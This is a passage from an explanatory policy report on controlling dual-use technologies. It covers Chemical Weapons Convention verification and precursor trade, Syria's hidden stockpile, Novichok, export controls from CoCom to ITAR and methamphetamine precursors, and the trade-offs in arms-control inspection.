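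No member requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and the end of 2024. A government that requests one may have to reveal its intelligence, and if inspectors find nothing, it embarrasses itself and risks a challenge in return. Members have preferred to raise their suspicions privately. The power to request these inspections may still deter some cheating, but it has gone unused for so long that a government planning to cheat has little reason to expect one.

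### Limits on trade

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may trade Schedule 1 chemicals only with each other. Since 2000 the same has been true of Schedule 2 chemicals, so nobody in a member state can legally sell drums of thiodiglycol to Egypt, Israel, North Korea or South Sudan, the four countries outside the treaty. Retail goods and weak mixtures are exempt, so pens with thiodiglycol in their ink can still be sold there. Members may export a Schedule 3 chemical to a non-member if its government signs an end-use certificate, in which it names the final user, the quantity and the purpose and promises not to pass the chemical on. Seven members declared such exports for 2023, to three non-members.

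These limits make it expensive to stay out of the treaty, but they do not stop a member from buying precursors for a secret programme, because trade between members is mostly unrestricted.

The Australia Group tries to control weapons chemicals that industry also needs. Australia formed it in 1985, after United Nations investigators had confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons. It now includes about 40 countries and the European Union, but not China or Russia. Its members keep common lists of precursors, and of equipment such as corrosion-resistant reactors, for which an exporter needs a licence. Thiodiglycol is the first entry on the precursor list. The group has no treaty and no inspectors, and each government makes its own decisions. Members tell each other which sales they refuse, and a government is supposed to consult the member that refused a sale before approving a similar one.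 Otherwise a buyer could try one country after another.

### One shipment of thiodiglycol

Suppose a British factory makes 300 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year, and a Vietnamese textile ink maker orders eight tonnes. Vietnam belongs to the Convention but not to the Australia Group.

1. Before the year starts, the factory tells the British government how much thiodiglycol it expects to make, and after the year ends it reports what it actually made. The government sends both declarations to the OPCW. At 300 tonnes, the factory is well above the inspection threshold.
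2. The factory applies for an export licence. The Convention does not require an end-use certificate for a sale between members, but British licensing officials ask for a similar document. In it the buyer states what the chemical is for and promises not to use it in weapons.
3. The officials consider whether the ink company exists, whether eight tonnes is a plausible order for its size, and whether any other member of the Australia Group has turned it down. They can also consult the intelligence services.
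4. The drums go to Vietnam. Each government adds the shipment to its yearly totals, and the OPCW compares the two sets of figures.
5. The ink company uses more than one tonne, so it has to declare this to its own government. It uses less than ten tonnes, so the OPCW cannot send a routine inspection. Once the company has mixed the thiodiglycol into ink, nobody follows it any further.

Most of the protection comes in the third step, from officials who know the trade and are willing to refuse a sale. After that, the system depends on the buyer's promise and two sets of paperwork. For a Schedule 3 chemical, even the fifth step would be missing, because sites declare production and trade but not consumption, according to UK government guidance.

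Exporting and importing countries often declare different figures for the same transfer. In 2023, members declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the declaration threshold, and the two sides' figures disagreed in 567 of them, or 70%. Some mismatches have had a mundane cause. According to the WTO, governments had no agreed understanding of the words "import" and "export" until 2008, when the treaty's members adopted a common meaning for their declarations. Most mismatches are probably clerical, but with hundreds of innocent ones each year, a real diversion would be hard to pick out. Nobody can account for the world's thiodiglycol as closely as nuclear inspectors account for declared uranium.

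### The numbers so far

The OPCW has verified the destruction of every stockpile that members declared, a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons from eight countries. The NACWC records that the last item was a sarin-filled rocket, which workers at the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky processed on 7 July 2023. Members also declared 97 chemical weapons factories, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use.

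This disarmament is remarkable, but it is weak evidence that precursor controls work. Russia and the United States owned well over 90% of the total. They had made the weapons decades earlier in their own factories and gave them up because they no longer wanted them.

The OPCW's inspections of industry are more relevant. It completed its 3,000th in August 2015, according to Diplomat Magazine (2015), and its yearly counts since then bring the total to nearly 4,700 by the end of 2024. It carried out 241 a year until 2019, 82 in 2020 during the pandemic, and 200 in 2024. In March 2026 the UK government was still calling for a return to 241 in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026). At the 2024 rate, inspectors would visit an average Schedule 2 site about every five and a half years and an average Schedule 3 site about every 37 years.

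The inspectors recorded no uncertainties about compliance in 2024. Eleven inspections left issues that needed further attention, and in 108 of the 200 inspections, the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. Three of the plants were not subject to inspection and were inspected only because someone had filled in the forms wrongly. No routine inspection is known to have uncovered a secret weapons programme. Inspections may deter people from misusing declared plants, or anyone with a secret programme may keep it somewhere else, and we can't tell which from these figures.

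### Iraq and Aum Shinrikyo

Iraq bought the ingredients for its chemical weapons on the open market. In the 1980s its purchasing agents presented themselves as a state pesticide enterprise and ordered precursors from companies in Europe, the United States and Asia. The Dutch trader Frans van Anraat supplied more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol, and in 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes. Iraq later told United Nations inspectors that it had made about 2,850 tonnes of mustard gas. The Convention did not yet exist, and export rules differed between countries. Even after the Australia Group first met, shipments continued for about three years because middlemen gave false destinations and the early lists were short and unevenly enforced.

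Export controls could not have stopped Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, because it bought its chemicals within Japan through front companies. The sect built a sarin plant near Mount Fuji and used the sarin to kill people in the town of Matsumoto in June 1994. In March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Neighbours had complained about fumes from the plant, and months before the Tokyo attack the police had soil samples containing sarin residues. The police were planning a raid when the attack took place.

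The Convention, which came into force two years later, requires each member to ban chemical weapons for everyone on its territory, so police can now act against such a group before it attacks. The declaration rules would probably have helped less, because a group that secretly makes sarin will not declare it, and one that buys Schedule 3 chemicals does not have to declare what it does with them.

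### Syria's missing weapons

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. It declared its stockpile, and other countries shipped the chemicals out in 2014 and destroyed them. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

Inspectors soon found inconsistencies in the declaration. Under questioning, Syria amended it 20 times, adding another production facility, four research sites and activities involving six more warfare agents. In November 2018, inspectors found a Schedule 2 chemical at a research centre in Barzah, and six years later Syria still had not explained it. By the end of 2024, the OPCW had raised 26 issues with the declaration and settled only seven. Members had suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but this did not persuade the government to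 cooperate.

President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that a team found dozens of undeclared munitions in May 2026, including aerial bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to the briefing in the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Russia's delegate said the OPCW had long ago compromised itself and others should check the findings, but the new Syrian government confirmed the discovery, which fits what inspectors had been reporting for twelve years.

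Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that Fernando Arias, the OPCW's director-general at the time, said Assad's government had "unsuccessfully attempted to mislead" the agency. The attempt failed in the sense that the inspectors never accepted the declaration, but the government kept the weapons. Laboratory samples and inconsistent records showed that something was missing, but the inspectors could not find it until the people hiding it had lost power.

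The count may never be complete. The OPCW has information on more than 100 other places that may have played a part in the programme, and by May 2026 it had visited just over 20 locations. At a site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after Syria had reported them. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, quoted by Flatoff, doubts that a fully accurate declaration will ever be possible, partly because of Israeli air strikes. Members have nevertheless rewarded Syria's cooperation. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that Syria got its vote back in July. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

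### The late listing of Novichok

Soviet chemists began developing the Novichok family of nerve agents in the 1970s. Governments that knew the formulas kept them secret, partly to avoid teaching others, and the agents were missing from the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules for more than 20 years. In March 2018, attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died in July after her partner found the discarded bottle of nerve agent.

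The treaty's members added the agents to Schedule 1 in November 2019, the first time they had changed the schedules. Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, had made its own proposals, which the OPCW's staff evaluated that January (OPCW, 2020).

The attack was illegal even before the agents were listed, because the general purpose criterion covers any poison. The listing added a duty to declare the agents and limits on producing and trading them. The new entries did not include every related compound, and chemists can alter a molecule faster than 193 governments can agree to amend the list. In August 2020, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a closely related compound that was not listed.

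### Does high civilian value defeat control?

Civilian demand has made weapons chemicals harder to control, but not impossible. The more useful a chemical is to industry, the higher its thresholds are and the less often it is checked. Still, the Chemical Weapons Convention has survived a large volume of trade. In 2023 its members moved about 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals and about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals across borders. Industry gets the chemicals it needs, and more than 5,000 sites in 80 countries are open to inspection.

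The Convention also does not depend on a chokepoint like enrichment. Armies in the First World War made mustard gas by more than one method, not all of which used thiodiglycol. A buyer who cannot get thiodiglycol has to make it or find another method, which takes time and may attract attention. Determined groups have still managed to make mustard gas. The OPCW, for example, found reasonable grounds to believe that the Islamic State fired it at the Syrian town of Marea in September 2015.

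The Convention does give inspectors something definite to count. Thiodiglycol is the same molecule in every country, and a competent laboratory can identify it. The OPCW has approved 30 laboratories in 25 countries to analyse environmental samples. But a positive result can be ambiguous. Mustard gas breaks down into thiodiglycol in the soil and in the body, so a trace of thiodiglycol may come from a weapon or from ink, and inspectors need to know what else was on the site.

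Industrial-scale production is also easier to control because it takes place in fixed plants, which need permits and employ people who would notice a change of product. Inspectors can return to the same site years later, and governments can punish licensed companies that lie. These checks do little to stop people who build their own plant, as Aum Shinrikyo did, although a secret plant on the scale of Iraq's would be much harder to hide.

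Perhaps the treaty's least predictable advantage was the chemical industry's support. Iraq's purchases had embarrassed the companies, and their representatives helped negotiators design inspections that would protect trade secrets. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the industry's main association warned that staying out could cost American companies about $600 million a year in exports, because the treaty limited trade with non-members. In return, the companies had to accept annual forms and occasional inspections, a far lighter burden than governments imposed when they shut down suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients. The Convention came close to an outright ban only for Schedule 1 chemicals, which hardly anyone was selling.

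## What happens when the technology can be bought elsewhere?

Almost every country belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a buyer who is refused thiodiglycol in one country has few others to try. Most export controls bind far fewer governments. A company that obeys such a control may lose the order to a foreign competitor, and the buyer still gets the goods.

### The legal test

American law has a formal test for foreign availability. It is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, the rules of the Commerce Department office that licenses dual-use exports. A controlled item has to meet four conditions:

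- Available in fact. The buyer's country makes a comparable item or can get one from a third country.
- Foreign source. The supplier is outside American jurisdiction.
- Sufficient quantity. There is enough to make the American control ineffective. For a country the controls target, such as China, this means enough to meet its military needs.
- Comparable quality. The foreign item is like the American one in function, technical approach, performance, ease of maintenance and service life.

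A crude copy that soon breaks down would not meet the quality condition, and a few smuggled machines would probably not meet the quantity condition. Both conditions also matter for Chinese substitutes for American AI chips and for rival models that match a restricted one.

Suppose the Bureau refuses an American company a licence to sell a grinding machine to China. The company has 90 days to argue that China can buy an equivalent from, say, a Swiss firm. It can send in the Swiss firm's catalogue, sales receipts, photographs or statements from people who have seen the machine at work. If the evidence looks adequate, the Bureau opens an assessment and asks the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies what they know. The Secretary of Commerce then has four months to decide. If the Secretary agrees, the company gets the licence for the quantity it applied for. A company can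 also ask the Bureau to stop requiring licences for the item altogether.

The president can keep the control anyway for six months, and for up to 12 more if Congress hears that negotiations are making progress. During that time, the United States must try to persuade the foreign supplier's government to stop the sales. If it fails, the Bureau has to lift the control after 18 months at most.

Companies seem to use the procedure very little. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, a notice about paperwork, estimates that two respondents will each spend 255 hours on it. The procedure applies only to controls imposed for national security, not foreign policy. It is also out of date. In June 2026 its list of target countries still included Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which have belonged to NATO since 2004.

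### What a delay is worth

A small model shows why foreign availability matters so much. A government that imposes a control gains the value of the delay until another supplier steps in. It pays in sales that its own companies lose, and later in the growth of the new supplier, which starts to compete with them in other markets. Over *H* years,

net benefit = *v* · *T* − *s* · *H* − *g* · (*H* − *T*)

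where *T* is the delay in years, *v* the value of each year of delay, *s* the yearly sales lost to the control, and *g* the yearly damage from the new competitor once it exists. With invented figures of $3 billion for *v*, $1 billion for *s*, $0.5 billion for *g* and ten years for *H*, the results in billions of dollars are:

| Who can supply the buyer | Delay | Value of delay | Lost sales | Rival's growth | Net benefit |
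|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier, and a newcomer needs eight years | 8 years | 24 | 10 | 1 | +13 |
| Three allied suppliers who all keep to the agreement | 8 years | 24 | 10 | 1 | +13 |
| Three allied suppliers, one of whom breaks it after three years | 3 years | 9 | 10 | 3.5 | −4.5 |
| One supplier outside the alliance, who needs a year to expand | 1 year | 3 | 10 | 4.5 | −11.5 |

Three allies can control a technology as well as a single supplier if they all keep the agreement, but even fairly reliable allies may not keep it long enough. The control breaks even at a delay of about 4.3 years. Suppose each of the government's two partners has a 10% chance of breaking the agreement in any year. The chance that both keep it for a given year is 81%, and the expected delay, capped at eight years, is 0.81 + 0.81² + … + 0.81⁸, or about 3.5 years. On average the control then loses $2.8 billion.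 If the yearly risk is 5% for each partner, the expected delay is 5.2 years and the control gains $3.1 billion.

A government can limit its losses by lifting the control. In the last case, lifting it after a year reduces the loss from $11.5 billion to $2.5 billion, provided the old customers come back, but the competitor remains. The result also depends heavily on *v*, which nobody can measure. In the last case, the control would pay for itself if a year's delay were worth $14.5 billion, and a government might well value a year without a new nuclear power more highly than that.

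### CoCom

The United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989, bringing the total to 17. CoCom was an informal agreement rather than a treaty because some governments did not want to draw attention to their trade restrictions (Lind and Mastanduno, *Hard Then, Harder Now*, 2025).

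Officials met in Paris to negotiate lists of nuclear goods, weapons and dual-use industrial goods, including computers, telephone equipment and machine tools. They decided by consensus, so any member could block a new entry or another member's request for an exception. Each government then issued its own licences and policed its own companies. Neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland made many of the same goods, and the United States negotiated separate agreements with them. It later did the same with Austria, Finland and South Korea as their industries caught up.

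Lind and Mastanduno think CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its lists were short. In the 1970s American officials decided that the ability to manufacture a product mattered more than the product itself. But civilian and military factories use the same manufacturing knowledge, so the Pentagon's list of critical technologies soon covered fifteen broad areas. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States pressed its partners to restrict even personal computers, though *The Economist* pointed out that they were on sale almost everywhere.

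Members were meanwhile granting each other thousands of exceptions a year. Under one of them, an American company sold the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. As Washington requested more exceptions, its partners wanted more too, and some members ignored the rules.

In the best-known violation, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer Kongsberg supplied a Leningrad shipyard in the early 1980s with computer-controlled milling machines that could cut quieter submarine propellers. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, the Norwegian export papers listed the equipment as spare parts for a civilian plant, while the Japanese papers listed an older model that CoCom did not control. The suppliers kept updating the software until 1984. Toshiba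 Machine had turned the Soviet buyers down before, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling them similar machines. The French government later said those machines were only slightly above the CoCom limit.

When the sale became public in 1987, the United States imposed trade penalties on the companies. Soviet submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived, so it's not clear how much the machines mattered. The case does show how one ally's sale can make another's refusal to sell ineffective. Toshiba had been losing business to a competitor also covered by the agreement, and refusing the order no longer kept the technology from the Soviet navy.

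Allies also defied the United States openly. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, Washington tried to stop European companies from supplying a pipeline for Soviet gas. European governments told the companies to fulfil their contracts, and the sanctions had almost no effect on the Soviet Union. Margaret Thatcher, usually a close ally, complained that the sanctions were causing layoffs in Britain.

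The Soviet Union also stole a great deal of technology. By the early 1980s, around a thousand KGB agents were working to obtain it from abroad. The US Defense Department used documents from a Soviet informant to calculate that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

Galeev and Sastry know about these leaks and still conclude that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes". Some evidence supports this. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The economist Philip Hanson studied Soviet purchases of Western technology and judged that the embargo had "probably" been an important constraint on the Soviet military. After a decade of successful theft, the Soviet Union was still at least four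 years behind in microelectronics.

These estimates are not very solid. Mountain's figure is far below the 10–12 years that his department later gave for roughly the same period. Both come from officials who were responsible for the controls or wanted them tightened. We also can't tell from a lead alone what caused it.

Lind and Mastanduno attribute most of the gap to the Soviet economy. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and a new machine could disrupt production. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western chip, Western companies were making a better one. A truck factory, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee could all be competing for the same IBM computer. The managers of one chemical plant asked their British suppliers to expand the instruction "open valve A" to include how many times to turn the valve and in which direction.

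But bad management and export controls may have reinforced each other. A factory that buys a machine illegally usually has to do without the manufacturer's training, spare parts and repairs, and Soviet factories coped badly without them. A better-run economy would have got more out of the same smuggled goods. CoCom therefore probably did slow Soviet military technology, though how much is unknown.

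CoCom's members disbanded it in 1994, after the Soviet threat had gone. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia. They share a list of sensitive goods, but each government decides for itself which exports to allow.

### American satellites

CoCom included most of the important suppliers, but in 1998 Congress tried to control satellites without the cooperation of the other countries that made them. American companies had helped China investigate failed rocket launches, and members of Congress feared that the advice would improve Chinese missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market*, Congress reclassified all satellites and their parts as weapons. From 1999, exporters needed approval under the State Department's arms rules, known as ITAR, even to sell an ordinary communications satellite to an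 ally.

The American share of world revenue from satellite manufacturing fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014). Foreign companies advertised their products as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no American parts that would bring them under the rules. The French company Alcatel announced an ITAR-free satellite in the early 2000s. Its market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, according to The Space Review.

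The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) found that the State Department refused fewer than 1% of export applications between 2003 and 2006, yet companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales because of the rules. They blamed delays, since approval to share technical information with a foreign customer took more than three months on average. Some companies also said that the European Space Agency was telling European manufacturers to find parts outside the United States, and the agency paid to develop replacements.

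The fall in market share, which Lind and Mastanduno attribute to the controls, may also have had other causes. The telecommunications industry went into a severe downturn at the same time, and customers ordered fewer satellites. The American share of all commercial communications satellites fell by 20%, but its share of those in geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite stays above the same place on Earth, fell by only 10%. One likely reason for the difference is that American companies had built large fleets for lower orbits, such as Iridium's, just before the rules changed. Those orders would have made the American share unusually high in the late 1990s. European governments also preferred to buy from their own industries, regardless of ITAR.

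Industry estimates of the damage differed widely. Companies reported $2.35 billion, or $588 million a year. The manufacturers' lobby put lost satellite revenue at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, more than three times as much per year, according to SpaceWar's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012). Both figures came from companies that wanted looser rules. Via Satellite (2008) quotes an engineers' association that described the restrictions as "slowly crippling" American technology, but the laboratory found the space industry as a whole was healthy. The industry's workforce had grown by 22% in four years, and exports brought in less than a tenth of its revenue.

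Still, there is good evidence that the rules did some of the damage. Foreign companies advertised "ITAR-free" satellites, which would have made little sense if their customers had not cared about the rules. It is harder to find a benefit, since Europe could make comparable satellites. The Departments of Defense and State (2012) concluded that two types of satellite and their related parts contained no technology unique to the American military industry and were not critical to national security. In 2014 the government moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's looser rules but kept the ban on exports to China. By then European companies had spent 15 years learning to do without American parts.

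### Two suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients

An illegal drug market reacts within weeks, whereas satellite orders take years, and by then a change in market share can have many causes. Methamphetamine makers got the drug's main ingredients, ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, from the same supply that drug companies use for cold remedies. Only nine factories in the world produced them, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*. In mid-1995 the US government shut down two suppliers that had been diverting these chemicals to the drug trade.

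Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared the drug's price and purity, hospital and treatment admissions, drug tests and arrests before and after the shutdown. The figures for heroin and cocaine barely changed, though they should have changed too if hospitals had altered their record-keeping or police had cracked down on drugs in general.

| Measure | Change after the shutdown | Recovery |
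|---|---|---|
| Price | tripled | back to its old level within 4 months |
| Purity | fell from 90% to 20% | close to its old level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | fell by 50% | close to their old level within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | fell by 35% | close to their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | fell by 50% | close to their old level within 18 months |

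Property crime and violent crime did not fall substantially.

The comparison with other drugs makes this much better evidence than anything we have on CoCom, but it can't separate the effect of the shutdown from that of other measures against methamphetamine. A federal law from the same year tightened controls on the drug's ingredients. In *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray list studies that credit the law with reducing hospital admissions in California by 48% and arrests by about half. These figures are so close to Dobkin and Nicosia's that they may measure the same fall.

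The recovery was quick because the companies were easier to replace than the factories. Traffickers switched to other ingredients and found other distributors at home and abroad, according to the Office of Justice Programs' *Methamphetamine Precursor Chemical Control 1990s*. The United States needed help from other governments to reach the supply behind the distributors, and Switzerland, the Czech Republic and India cooperated closely. Another large fall in hospital admissions followed a further federal control in 1997. Admissions began to rise again after a year, but were still below their earlier level eight years later.

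Later American laws restricted shop sales of cold remedies used to make methamphetamine. In one study of 35 states, police found 36% fewer illegal laboratories, but the drug's price and consumption did not change. Mexican producers had replaced the lost supply. In the parts of the country farthest from the Mexican border, imports rose from about 40% of the market to between 60% and 75%. Without the extra imports, the effect on price would have been roughly three to six times as large.

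Of the 37 interventions that Giommoni and colleagues reviewed, 14 worked and 23 did not. The failures targeted chemicals that producers weren't using, affected only small producers, or left traffickers free to change suppliers or routes. Traffickers have continued to adapt, relying increasingly on a different group of ingredients between 2014 and 2021, according to the United Nations drugs office, UNODC. When governments began to control some of those ingredients, traffickers in some countries went back to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine.

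A few effects lasted much longer. In 2006 the United States began to regulate sodium permanganate, a chemical used in making cocaine, whose American production and exports had surged a few years earlier. The price of cocaine doubled, and the number of people who had used it in the past year fell by 32%. Eight years later, use had hardly recovered. Colombia and Mexico were also fighting the cocaine trade in those years, so the regulation may not have caused all of the change. But it closed off a direct substitute for a chemical the United States already controlled, whereas traffickers still had several substitutes after the 1995 shutdown.

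### When few suppliers are enough

A control can delay access to goods only until a newcomer learns to make them or an existing supplier agrees to sell them. Either can happen quickly, even when there are few suppliers.

Having few suppliers is enough for a control to work when the government has power over all of them and needs only a short pause. The United States did not need allies to close two companies on its own territory, and hospitals then had fewer methamphetamine patients for more than a year. A short pause can also be enough if the buyer has a deadline. An army that needs parts for a war this year gains little from a factory that will open in five years. Lind and Mastanduno think that controls on chokepoints work best in the short term, before the target has time to adapt.

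The agreement also has to last if the buyer can wait. The Soviet Union wanted better electronics throughout the Cold War, so CoCom had to survive changes of government and slumps in its members' export industries. It had unusual advantages, because nearly all its members belonged to alliances against the Soviet Union, and trade with the Soviet bloc was at most a tenth of their total trade. Members still quarrelled constantly, mainly because some stood to lose more sales than others or felt less threatened.

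Analysts disagree about whether stronger institutions would help. Galeev and Sastry want governments to build up joint enforcement and track goods after they leave the factory, which CoCom never managed to do. Lind and Mastanduno warn that a formal body could drive away countries that would quietly cooperate with a short list but don't want to choose sides in public. CoCom's history partly supports both views. Its members followed the rules best when the lists were short, but Toshiba might have kept refusing the Soviet order if someone had stopped the French sales.

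Controls can also become ineffective sooner because the customers they turn away may give a new supplier its first sales. In the satellite business, even allies paid to develop replacements for American parts. This risk is greatest for goods that many legitimate customers want and that many competent engineers could learn to make within a few years. A government that controls such goods without other countries' cooperation may end up facing both the original threat and a new competitor.

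## When can an inspector tell a forbidden use from a permitted one?

Export controls depend on sellers refusing to supply a buyer. When rival governments agree to limit their own weapons, each has to check on the others, which is hard if the forbidden activity looks like ordinary industry. A battleship under construction is easy to recognise, but a tank of bacteria could be for making a vaccine or a weapon.

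*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that the arms-control agreements possible for a technology depend largely on how easily its harmful uses can be distinguished from permitted ones and how deeply it is integrated into a country's economy and military. An agreement needs more monitoring when the uses are hard to distinguish, and that monitoring exposes more when the technology is deeply integrated. For example, inspectors who search a drone factory for armed drones will also see the designs of its commercial models and learn how many drones the country could build in a war.

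Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by a technology's physical form, how engineers develop it, how armies deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert the civilian version. They judge integration by the range of uses and the cost of each unit. Combining the two gives four situations:

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970. Few obstacles to agreement (2 cases). | Battleships. States watch from outside or restrict where inspectors can go (16 cases). |
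| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology. States need intrusive inspections and can tolerate them (6 cases). | Satellites since 1970. States need intrusive inspections but find them too revealing (5 cases). |

A technology can move from one cell to another, as satellites did. In the early 1960s, American intelligence agencies could tell a scientific satellite from a weapon fairly easily. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. They also feared that inspections would expose their most sensitive military satellites. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

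To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed all 24 kinds of weapons and weapon platforms that states have used in the modern era. They split those that changed greatly over time into separate cases, which gave 29 cases. For each case, they wrote a history, scored both properties as high or low, and looked at which agreements states had signed or failed to sign. Among the five cases in the bottom right cell, which they call the "dead zone", they found only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. Among the 16 in the top right cell, eight had agreements with no cooperative monitoring, and seven had inspections with limits on where inspectors could go. The top left cell looks the most promising, but it contains only two cases.

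### What inspectors learn by accident

Governments sign few arms agreements, even though an agreement should save both sides money. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the reason is a transparency–security trade-off. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also make the host country easier to attack.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that offers it concessions not to. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, the first state will keep the deal when

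(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) · *S* ≥ *λ* · *G* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period, *τ* the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded, *G* the gain from the new weapon and *k* the cost of trying. *S* is the largest reward the other state can offer, which a state loses if it is caught cheating. The expression in brackets is the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because monitoring catches it or because the attempt succeeds and becomes known.

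Suppose *λ* is 10%, *S* is 10 and *k* is 1. Monitoring then has to catch at least 44% of attempts if the weapon is worth 60, and at least 89% if it is worth 100. But access has an upper limit, beyond which the monitoring state learns so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. If that limit comes at a detection rate of 70%, the two states can reach a deal over the weapon worth 60 but not the one worth 100. Without the limit, they could reach a deal over a weapon of any value, because the host could admit more inspectors.

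The great powers faced this limit between the world wars. They agreed to restrict battleships without inspections because spies could see the ships being built. Restricting armies and air forces would have required inspections, and the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

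Iraq is a more disputed example. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections, especially of Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. The office had hidden weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. This seems too strong, because it assumes that proof of disarmament would have satisfied the United States, which also wanted Saddam gone.

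In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union found a way to reduce the trade-off while negotiating a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles, which were small and mobile enough to escape satellites. American negotiators first demanded inspections anytime, anywhere, but then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They settled on a sensor at a missile factory that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted missiles made there. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide incompetence, and the two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

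The success of an earlier agreement on long-range missiles is harder to explain. A proposed freeze failed in 1964, partly because the Americans wanted to inspect rockets and launch sites that the Soviet Union used for both satellites and warheads. In 1972 the two countries limited these missiles without inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the change to the missiles' move into underground silos and the fact that they no longer looked like space rockets. Coe and Vaynman attribute it to better spy satellites. The two changes came at about the same time, and Vaynman, an author of both papers, has not settled on one explanation.

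### Earthquakes and underground tests

From 1958 to 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests. Other countries can detect a test in the atmosphere from its radioactive debris, and one in the ocean from its sound. From a distance, they can detect a deep underground test only from the shaking of the ground, which earthquakes also cause. When the talks began, scientists had data from just one such test, according to Richards and Zavales (1996), *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*.

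The scientists knew of one way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move upwards at every distant station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and at some stations the ground first moves downwards. But when the signal is weak, background vibration can hide the first movement.

In 1958 experts from both sides designed a network of 160 to 170 land stations. They expected it to identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT). American tests that October suggested the threshold was nearer 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton test. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the real number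 was about zero.

Part of the error came from converting the strength of the seismic signal into the size of the explosion. In this early period Romney apparently used the formula

*m* = 3.9 + ⅔ · log₁₀ *Y*

where *m* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons. By this formula a magnitude of 4.75 means about 19 kilotons. Later measurements gave about 10 kilotons for tests in Nevada and only 2.5 for the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, where the geology was different. In 1960 both sides had proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75. Such a ban would have restricted Soviet tests much more than American ones, and neither government seems to have realised it.

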